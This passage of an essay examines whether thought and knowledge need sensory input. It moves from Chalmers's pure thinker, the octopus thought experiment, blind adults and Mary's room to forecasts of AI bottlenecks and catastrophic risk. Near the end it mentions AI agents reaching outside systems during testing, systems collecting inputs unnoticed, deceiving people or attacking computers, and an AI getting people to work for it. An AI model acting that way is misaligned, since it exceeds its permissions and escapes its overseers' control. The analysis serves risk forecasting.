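Chalmers calls a being that can think but has never been able to sense a pure thinker. It also lacks mental images. He defines sensing broadly, as anything that involves input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation. Bodily senses count, but awareness of one's own thoughts does not. He knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and he expects that such a person would never learn to think. His claim is only that some possible being could:

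1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, such as a computer that only does arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. None of the reasons that people have offered succeeds.
4. So a pure thinker is possible.

Most of the work goes into the third step. Chalmers considers several theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or the environment. He finds each of them plausible for some thoughts but not for all:

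| Theory | A thought it fits | Why it does not cover every thought |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts consist partly of sensory experience | Red | The evidence favours a non-sensory account of mathematical concepts |
| What we think depends on our environment | Water | Someone without senses could still think that two plus two is four |
| Thinking extends into tools outside the head | A memory kept in a notebook | The usual argument for this theory assumes that some thinking stays inside |
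| Thinking involves the body or movement | Dancing | Arithmetic may require mental action, but hardly bodily action |

Scientists might also discover that thinking has a hidden essence that requires senses, much as they discovered that water is H₂O. A machine without senses would then do something that only resembled thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that our concept of thinking is not so centred on humans, and that a machine that schminked would be on a par with a human who thinks.

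The second step is easier to doubt. People can seem to conceive of things that turn out to be impossible, and Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive. A defender of grounding could ask what makes a state inside the sealed computer stand for the number two rather than for nothing. The most promising answer is the state's role in the computer's reasoning, such as how it is used in addition and what follows from it. This answer is convincing for numbers, though less so for tomatoes, because there is little more to the number two than its relations to other numbers.

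Chalmers largely accepts this difference. He thinks that a pure thinker could have concepts such as "I", "cause", "law" and "truth", and could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could even consider detailed scientific theories, if they described only how certain quantities relate to one another. But it could not fully grasp red, loudness or pain, and it could think about a particular person or substance only by description, as "whoever has such-and-such characteristics".

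The pure thinker could more plausibly form a concept of time than of colour. Chalmers suggests that it might do so by noticing that one thought follows another. This would give it the order of its thoughts, as Lamport's counters give the order of events, but not necessarily how many seconds each thought lasted. It could then think of noon as a particular point in some repeating process.

A pure thinker may be able to think about the outside world without knowing what that world is like. Chalmers says that if it can observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of their causes. Otherwise, it can invent any number of theories of physics but has little basis for preferring the true ones. His position therefore does not support the claim that a system could work out the time without input.

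Language models do receive input, so Chalmers compares them with a being that can read and write but has no senses beyond language. This being could learn to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, as most of us did, because Obama partly caused those sentences. It could also use the word "red" knowledgeably without fully understanding it.

Chalmers rejects one argument that language models cannot think, which is that thought requires senses and language models have none. He does not claim that they do think. Language models may have a sense, if reading text counts as one, but he considers it more clearly false that thought requires senses.

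### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) defend a stricter view. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

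The octopus handles small talk well. But when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote this in reply to similar messages. Later, when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

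Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which concerns things outside language.
2. A system that learns only from text receives the expressions and nothing else.
3. The expressions alone do not determine what they are related to.
4. So such a system cannot learn meaning, however intelligent it is and however much text it receives.

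The octopus is assumed to be as intelligent as we like, so the argument, like the one about the sealed box, attributes its failure to its input. But unlike the box, the octopus receives messages that vary with what happens on the islands. For example, A writes about a bear because there is a bear. The limit on information therefore does not prevent the octopus from learning about the islands, and the third premise needs separate support.

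Suppose that "good morning" usually arrives after about eight hours of silence, and that A often mentions lunch about five hours later. The octopus could work out the length of the islanders' day and predict when A will next write that it is noon. It would then have linked "noon" to a point in a real cycle without seeing the sun.

Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the arrival times are more than text, but this would mean that very little extra input can provide some grounding. They make a similar concession about computer code. They argue that a model could not learn to run programs from code alone, but accept that published code includes tests that give the correct output for a given input. A learner designed to interpret these tests would have partial grounding.

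### What text carries from the world

A more general reply is that text preserves much of the world's structure, because the things people write about are related. Chalmers cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others on models that learned about colours from text alone. These models arranged the colours in nearly the same pattern as models that had also processed images. In such a pattern, for example, orange would lie between red and yellow.

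Structure is sometimes enough to match one set of symbols to another. Bender and Koller mention translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. If the octopus had a rich enough picture of the world, it might match English to that picture in a similar way. Bender and Koller admit that very accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that translation might not require understanding.

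This method fails if the structure is symmetrical. Suppose the octopus wants to know which way "clockwise" is. It might read in the islanders' messages that the hands of a clock move from the top towards the right, and that most people write with their right hand. A mirror-image world would fit these sentences equally well. To tell the two worlds apart, the octopus would need to share with the islanders at least one object that differs from its mirror image, and know which words described it.

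Matching also requires the octopus to know something that resembles what the messages are about. It could probably match the English number words to its own counting, but it might know of nothing like a coconut.

The catapult example is less convincing than it seems, because the octopus had only read everyday messages. B may never have seen a catapult either, but he could give useful advice if he had read about them. Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help the octopus, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can learn general patterns instead, just as we can add two numbers without having memorised their sum. The octopus's inability to pick out a coconut from a pile of objects is better evidence that it cannot connect words to things.

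Today's chatbots are a poor test of the argument because developers have usually trained them on data other than plain text, such as images or people's ratings of answers. Bender and Koller accept that such data can convey some meaning. *Language writ large* holds that language models have no sensory link between words and things, and suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints in human language that appear at a very large scale.

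Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes looking for measurable differences between models with and without grounding. If there are none, she sees little basis for claiming that grounding matters.

### From touch to sight

People who lack one sense provide another kind of evidence. In 1688, the Irish scholar William Molyneux sent Locke a question about a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke both thought he could not.

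The neuroscientists Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and their colleagues tested whether people who had just gained sight could recognise by eye a shape they had only felt. Their five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, had been blind from birth and could at most tell light from dark and locate a bright light. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, they felt or looked at a simple solid shape and then had to pick it out from two. They chose correctly 98 percent of the time when they used touch both times, and 92 percent when they used sight both times. When they felt the first shape and then had to recognise it by sight, they were right 58 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

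The researchers later retested three of the patients, one after only five days, with new shapes. This time the patients were right about 80 percent of the time, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*.

The first result seems to support Locke, but Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objects that the patients may not have seen the shapes well enough. They could match one seen shape to another, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains that they might have done this using simple features such as the number of lines. If so, the problem was poor vision, and better vision may explain some of the later improvement.

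Even if newly sighted people clearly failed to tell a cube from a sphere by sight, that would not show that a superintelligence would fail too. A cube has corners that we can both feel and see, and a sphere has none, so a newly sighted person might reason out which is which. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* notes that Molyneux's question is usually read as excluding such inferences, because it is about whether the two senses share a common spatial structure.

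The same paper compares this with recognising that something we see lasts as long as something we feel, which intuitively requires no learning. If this is right, duration does not belong to any one sense, and a being without most of our senses could still understand it. Colour, however, has no counterpart in touch from which a blind person could work out how it looks.

### What blind adults know about animals

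*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. Kim and colleagues also measured how briefly and consistently the sighted participants described their piles.

| Feature | Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words (higher is easier) |
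|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though colour is the easiest part of appearance to describe. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering what others told them, they should have agreed most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers without being told.

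The errors support this explanation. Half the blind participants answered that hippos have fur, and 30 percent that elephants do, which are reasonable guesses about mammals. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the wolf, but most blind participants chose the gorilla. 55 percent of blind participants answered that sharks have scales, compared with 20 percent of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference worked better than sight on this question.

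This is good evidence for the indirect-input claim. Blind people can work out much of what sight would show them, as long as the feature depends on something they already know. Colour depends much less on an animal's kind. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white, so a person can't infer their colour from their habitat or their place in the animal kingdom. A better reasoner with the same knowledge would probably still have to learn many animal colours one by one.

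Locke's explanation was that colour words mean too little to a blind person. He imagined a blind man who hears that marigolds are yellow and concludes that "yellow" refers to their texture. Blind people rarely make this mistake, though Kim and colleagues cannot fully rule out that having no experience of colour makes facts about it harder to learn. Kim and colleagues describe earlier research on Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* mentions a study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them.

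All these people could hear, touch things and talk to others, so the results show how well people can do without one sense, but not what someone could learn without any.

### Language models and the smell of a flower

A language model that has learned only from text is closer to the octopus. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. They compared the ratings with those of 829 people in one survey and 3,500 in another. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is, did not directly concern the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much we experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body.

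People do not agree perfectly either, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes the kind of training each model had.

| Model | Training data | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
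|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Text alone was therefore least adequate where grounding theorists would expect it to be. Training on images seems to have helped GPT-4. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual words are had a correlation of 0.27 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4's. The improvement also tended to be larger on scales more closely related to vision.

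But images cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini had them too and did no better than the text-only models on the sensory scales in the table. GPT-4 also improved from 0.38 to 0.58 on actions with the feet and legs, which it could not perform. Pictures of people walking might have helped, but so might other differences between the two models, and OpenAI has published little about those.

The text-only models may also have had information that their ratings did not reflect. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) cites several studies that found correlations between people's sensory experience and word embeddings, lists of numbers computed from which words tend to occur together. Ciaccio and Rinaldi consider it an open question how much sensory experience language already contains.

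Chalmers doubts that a powerful model would answer text questions better with images than with the same information in words. He notes that the versions of GPT-4 with and without images had very similar scores on most standardised exams. This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, because their text-only models did not receive the contents of all those images in words. The ratings also cannot show whether a model understands smell, because a model could learn exactly how people rate the smell of a flower without knowing what the smell is like.

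### What Mary lacks

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson published a thought experiment about what someone without a sense is missing. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people who see it. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

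Jackson concluded that Mary learns a new fact. He argued that since she already knew all the physical facts, some facts must not be physical, though he later changed his mind. David Lewis, who imagined the two gods, thought that she instead gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. A third view is that she becomes acquainted with red, much as someone who already knows all about a city becomes acquainted with it by seeing it for the first time.

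Mary clearly gains an ability, whatever else she gains. If someone had shown her an unlabelled red card as she left the room, she could not have been sure of its colour just by looking. But she could have identified it with an instrument that measures the wavelength of light, so a tool can make up for part of what she lacks.

It is harder to test whether Mary also learns a fact or becomes acquainted with something. Chalmers thinks that if she were an ideal reasoner, she might not be able to answer any new questions after leaving the room, though she might answer some faster. If so, we could not tell from her answers what seeing red had added.

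Mary's missing sense seems almost unnecessary here only because she already knows every physical fact. Other people discovered those facts using their eyes and instruments. A system trained on ordinary text knows far less than Mary and has gaps like those that led blind adults to guess that hippos have fur.

Now suppose that Mary's room also has no clock. She understands perfectly how clocks work and why the sun is highest around noon, but she does not know the hour. When she comes out and sees a clock showing three, she learns the indexical fact that it is now three in the afternoon. This requires no new ability, because she could already read pictures of clocks, and no acquaintance with anything like a colour.

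Somebody could also have told her the time through the door with a short series of yes-or-no answers, but probably no number of such answers could have shown her what red looks like. She would have to ask for the time again later, though, whereas she could remember red once she had seen it.

The meaning of "noon" depends mostly on relations, such as those between the sun, the Earth's rotation and the other hours of the day. Chalmers's pure thinker might grasp many of these relations, and text describes them in detail. A language model without a clock could therefore understand "noon" better than it understands "red", and it would need only a single timestamp to determine whether noon had come.

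## What the dispute means for forecasts of catastrophic risk

Forecasts of disasters caused by AI depend partly on whether the knowledge an AI lacks is something it could be told in seconds, as someone could tell Mary the time through the door, or something nobody knows yet, such as the result of a ten-year drug trial that hasn't started. An AI that had to wait for slow experiments would leave people more time to respond.

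### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes what might hold back a very intelligent system. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot. Amodei wants us to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

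He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. He expects five things to limit it:

| Limit | One of Amodei's examples | Whether intelligence can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take time | Partly, by finding methods that don't need live animals |
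| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | Partly, by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that attract one another move chaotically | Only slightly |
| Constraints from humans | The law sets requirements for clinical trials | Partly, by improving the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

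Suppose a project needs two years of thinking and eight year-long experiments, each of which depends on the one before. If an AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes eight years and a week instead of ten years. If the AI also finds a way to learn as much from two experiments as from eight, the project takes two years and a week, so most of the time saved comes from choosing better experiments.

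Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He thinks that more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, partly because people could have made many of them years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. By his account, biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

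This suggests people had failed to use information they already had, but the example is less clear than Amodei makes it seem. Biologists found the unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but showing that the sequences protect bacteria from infection took experiments with bacteria and viruses, published in 2007. A better reasoner might have guessed this sooner and gone straight to the right experiment, but would still have had to run it.

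A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that most of these limits can't be sped up or bypassed. Amodei's claim is weaker than this objection suggests, because he expects intelligence to overcome many of them over time. The two mainly disagree about how long that would take and how much would remain.

Amodei also doesn't conclude that these limits make AI safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about risks, he writes that the same level of AI raises "civilizational concerns" for him. A system that has to wait years to find out whether a drug slows ageing might still be able to do great harm in the meantime.

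### Limits outside the system

The AI researcher François Chollet reached a stronger conclusion in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, so progress keeps speeding up. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary, in which Chollet describes intelligence as "situational". On this view, a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence".

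The castaway illustrates Chollet's point, because a better brain would be of limited use to him without a watch, a laboratory or other people. But an AI could have all of these. If much of human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, an AI that can read the books and use the tools has access to it too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In it, MIRI points out that human brains work better than those of other primates in a very wide range of environments, even on the Moon, where human brains did not evolve to work.

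Chollet later described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him as comparing greater intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which eventually brings only marginal improvements. Towell thinks this is mostly wrong. The upper bound is plausible, since no system can get more information out of its input than the input contains. But the comparison doesn't show that people are close to the bound. Siffre was some way from it, because his cave diary contained a usable calendar and he didn't realise it.

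In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. They compare AI to electricity, which factories took about 40 years to use well because owners first had to reorganise the work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their view that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system rather than when they develop it. They add that many limits on the power of AI "are (and should be) external to those systems". So they treat some of these limits as rules that people can keep or abolish, and others as facts about the world.

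At a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan applied the argument to AI systems that improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he thinks developers may achieve some form of self-improvement in the lab, but he denies that superintelligence would automatically follow. New medical treatments, for example, often require trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing can replace them. He also thinks many tasks resemble long-range weather forecasting, where chaos sets a limit that people have nearly reached.

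Narayanan also argues that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit what people can do at most tasks. Someone from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. This is good evidence that inputs and tools matter a great deal. But it doesn't show that people would stay ahead, because an AI could use many of the same tools and learn faster. Narayanan accepts that people and AI are in a race, and thinks people can win it if they don't let AI act alone.

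The idea that people have nearly reached the limits is easier to dispute. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would do little better than trained people at forecasting and persuasion. Persuasion matters especially for catastrophic risk because it requires no laboratory and the other person's replies provide new input within seconds.

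Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of forecasts of catastrophe in general. In a 2024 essay included in *at a glance*, a list of their essays, they argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are "too unreliable to inform policy". That criticism applies to low estimates as well as high ones, so a belief in bottlenecks wouldn't justify a precise low number either.

### Using existing data better

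Others think that people have learned only a small part of what they could from existing data. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the speed of an AI's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. A need for new experiments would raise recalcitrance. But Bostrom thinks a machine that had learned to read well could quickly take in much of what people have written, which would lower it.

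In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Their forecast doesn't assume that an AI can do without sensory input, or even that it can work everything out by thought. In the book's main story, the AI gets people to do physical work for it.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents a disagreement between two researchers about how much data an AI would need. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects AI systems that do AI research to find much more efficient ways of learning. He argues that we know such methods exist because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that today's AI systems use. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while the self-driving car company Waymo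 needed vastly more data. A system with an efficient general method could learn a new field from a small sample of real examples.

The comparison with a teenager leaves out stored knowledge. A sixteen-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has spent more than 90,000 hours watching things move, using a brain shaped by evolution. The teenager's 20 hours show that a learner may need to add little to what it already knows, but 20 hours might not be enough without that knowledge. An AI, however, would also start with a lot of stored knowledge.

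Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that for many skills the data don't exist yet. Experts have some of the knowledge but have never written it down, and some depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed suspects it would take months to collect enough recordings, and that the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to the process.

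Developers can also train a model on synthetic data, which another model or program has produced. This works well in mathematics, where a system can write many problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Everything the system learns this way already follows from the axioms. But a model that knows little about a chip factory can't produce recordings that reveal how the factory works, because the data it invents contains no more information about the factory than the model already had. Sceptics call this a catch-22, since the model needs real data before it can produce useful synthetic data.

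Both sides accept that some experiments take a long time, and Transformer mentions that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. They mostly disagree about whether AI would take months or many years to transform the world, rather than about whether it ever could.

### What a well-chosen experiment can save

A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people do. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds stops a mould from growing, and that each test takes a week. Someone who tests one compound at a time will need about 500 tests on average, and 999 in the worst case. But if the compounds don't interfere with one another, ten tests are enough:

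1. Number the compounds from 0 to 999 and write each number in binary, using ten digits.
2. Prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on.
3. Test all ten mixtures at the same time.
4. Write 1 for each mixture that stops the mould and 0 for each that doesn't. The ten results spell the number of the right compound.

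This takes one week instead of nearly ten years. It uses no knowledge of chemistry, so a system that could rule out some compounds in advance might need fewer tests. Without such knowledge, no method can guarantee success with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations, too few to distinguish 1,000 compounds. Intelligence also cannot remove the week the mould takes to grow.

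Real experiments are rarely this convenient. Compounds do interfere with one another, more than one may work, and results are noisy. Scientists also often have to build special equipment to isolate the effect they want to measure, as titotal pointed out about the falling apple.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the most economical ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. A firm can easily use more of one input and less of the other if σ is high, but it needs them in fixed proportions if σ is zero, as a carmaker needs four wheels for each car body.

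A common formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) relates research output Y to data D and intelligence L:

Y = (½D^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Let D = 1 and L = 1 at first, so that Y = 1. The table shows what happens when intelligence increases a hundredfold while the amount of data stays the same:

| ρ | σ | Output with D = 1 and L = 100 | Highest possible output with D = 1 |
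|---|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −¼ | 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| ½ | 2 | 30.25 | No limit |

With ρ = −1, doubling intelligence from 100 to 200 raises output only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling the data instead raises it to 3.92. This is what Amodei means by low marginal returns to intelligence.

The table also shows that the limit on output can be high. With σ = 0.8, data still limit output, but a system could reach almost sixteen times its original output without more data. A forecast of catastrophe depends more on how high the limit is than on whether it exists.

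The formula also treats the amount of useful data as fixed when intelligence rises. If a more intelligent system chose experiments that were each ten times as informative, D would in effect rise to 10. With ρ = −1 and L = 100, output would be about 18 instead of 1.98. So even someone who thinks intelligence can't replace data may have to expect rapid progress if intelligence can make each experiment much more informative.

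Formulas with a positive ρ give the wrong output for empirical facts when there are no data. With ρ = ½, D = 0 and L = 100, output would be 25, but no amount of intelligence lets a sealed system tell the time. High values of σ can at best describe a range in which the system already has some data.

### Estimates for AI research

Economists have tried to estimate σ for AI research. They usually study whether researchers' thinking can replace computing power, which is a reasonable stand-in for data because AI researchers often test an idea by training a model and measuring the result.

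*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) presents two models that give opposite answers. In the baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so AI systems could speed up AI research without a matching increase in computing power. The second model accounts for the growing amount of computing power that experiments on the largest systems need. Its estimated elasticity of substitution is close to zero (σ ≈ 0), so extra thinking would bring almost no progress without more computing power.

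An example shows why the choice matters. If a laboratory has ten times as much computing power as before, but a full-scale experiment also needs ten times as much, the laboratory can run no more full-scale experiments than before. But if small experiments reliably predict what happens at full scale, the baseline is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu describe their work as a first estimate with limited data, and they plan randomised trials.

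*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a different formula, in which σ is exactly 1. About 70 percent of spending on research and development goes to labour, so it assumes that research effort grows in proportion to thinking raised to the power 0.7. A hundredfold increase in thinking would then multiply research effort by 100^0.7 ≈ 25. If this effort took a few years to produce new technology, rapid progress would be delayed but not prevented.

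But we can't predict the effect of a hundredfold increase in thinking from labour's current share of spending alone. If we keep the 70 percent share and set σ to 0.5 instead of 1, the same increase multiplies research effort by only about 3.3. To find σ, we would need to see how researchers adjust when one input becomes much cheaper or more plentiful than the other.

Research from 2026 has mostly clarified the possible bottlenecks without settling how strong they are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) adds human labour, data and several uses of computing power to its basic model as possible constraints on self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1, so the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. The outcome then depends on how fast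 the share of those tasks shrinks. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two models.

Published work is therefore compatible with research speeding up sharply or hardly at all. These figures all concern research, mostly into AI, and σ could be quite different for a biologist or someone planning a fraud.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

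If missing observations are the main obstacle, AI should progress faster in mathematics, which needs none, than in laboratory science. This seems to be roughly what has happened so far. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan says AI shows little of the creativity behind great scientific discoveries, but allows that there may be exceptions among the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AlphaZero, which could play any number of games against itself, learned chess in four hours, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades because a car has to learn safely on real roads.

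This comparison is only suggestive, because these fields differ in more than one way. A computer can often check a proof or the result of a chess game immediately, while a biologist may wait days or weeks for a result that is still ambiguous. Narayanan thinks AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to verify, which would explain the same pattern without reference to observation. Philosophy could help separate the two explanations, since much of it needs no new observations but its results are hard to check. If ease of checking explains the pattern, AI should make slower progress in philosophy than in mathematics.

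Experiments alone also don't guarantee good research. In 2026, Narayanan and others gave AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) a few thousand dollars and research questions from finished but unpublished AI papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. The agents could run experiments, so they probably didn't fail for lack of access to data. Better judgement might have helped, as it might have with the rules that no model found in ARIA's invented worlds. But two studies are too few to show how often this happens.

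### Systems that can get what they lack

Most of the argument so far has been about what a system could infer from fixed inputs, but a system with tools can obtain new ones. A language model without a clock could spend a long time estimating the hour from greetings and remarks about lunch, or it could ask the user for the time. An honest answer, given to the minute, would provide all 10.5 missing bits.

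Amodei's imagined AI has access to the internet and can order materials, give people instructions and control laboratory equipment. He objects to the common claim that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it, because he expects such a system to do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments. His list of limits would still apply, but the AI could respond to the "need for data" by starting to collect it at once, rather than having to do without it.

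To forecast catastrophic risk, we need to know what a superintelligence could deduce from a few frames of video, and also what other sources of information it can reach, how long each new input takes to arrive and whether anyone would notice the system collecting it. People matter as much as instruments, because a system that can only exchange text with one person can still ask that person to look something up, run a test or connect it to something else.

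In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents had reached outside systems during testing. So developers can't assume that a system lacks an input just because they meant to withhold it.

### What a missing input protects against

A missing input offers the most protection when the system can neither infer it nor get it quickly. For example, a well-chosen random password can't be inferred from other facts about the world. A long physical experiment takes time even if the system has already guessed the most likely result. Such experiments may also require buildings, materials and staff, which other people can see if they look.

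Leaving information out of the training data gives weaker protection if the system can infer it from what it already knows. Blind adults could infer a lot about the shapes of animals but much less about their colours. Similarly, a model might reconstruct general principles that its developers had removed, but not arbitrary details. The developers would have to test the model to find out what it couldn't reconstruct, and the results wouldn't show what a better reasoner could infer from the same training data.

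Some kinds of harm need little new knowledge about the physical world. A system that deceives people or attacks computers gets feedback within seconds and can try again. It could also do harm while it waited for a slow experiment to finish, so we can't infer from the longest delay on Amodei's list how much time people have before the first serious danger. To estimate that time, a forecaster would have to work out which inputs each route to disaster requires.

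A missing input can also cause accidents. The times that ChatGPT invented for Husk's mile were harmless, but a system that controlled a power station and acted on an invented reading could do serious damage even if it had no goal of causing harm. More intelligence might make such accidents less likely, because a better reasoner could recognise that it lacked the reading and ask for it.
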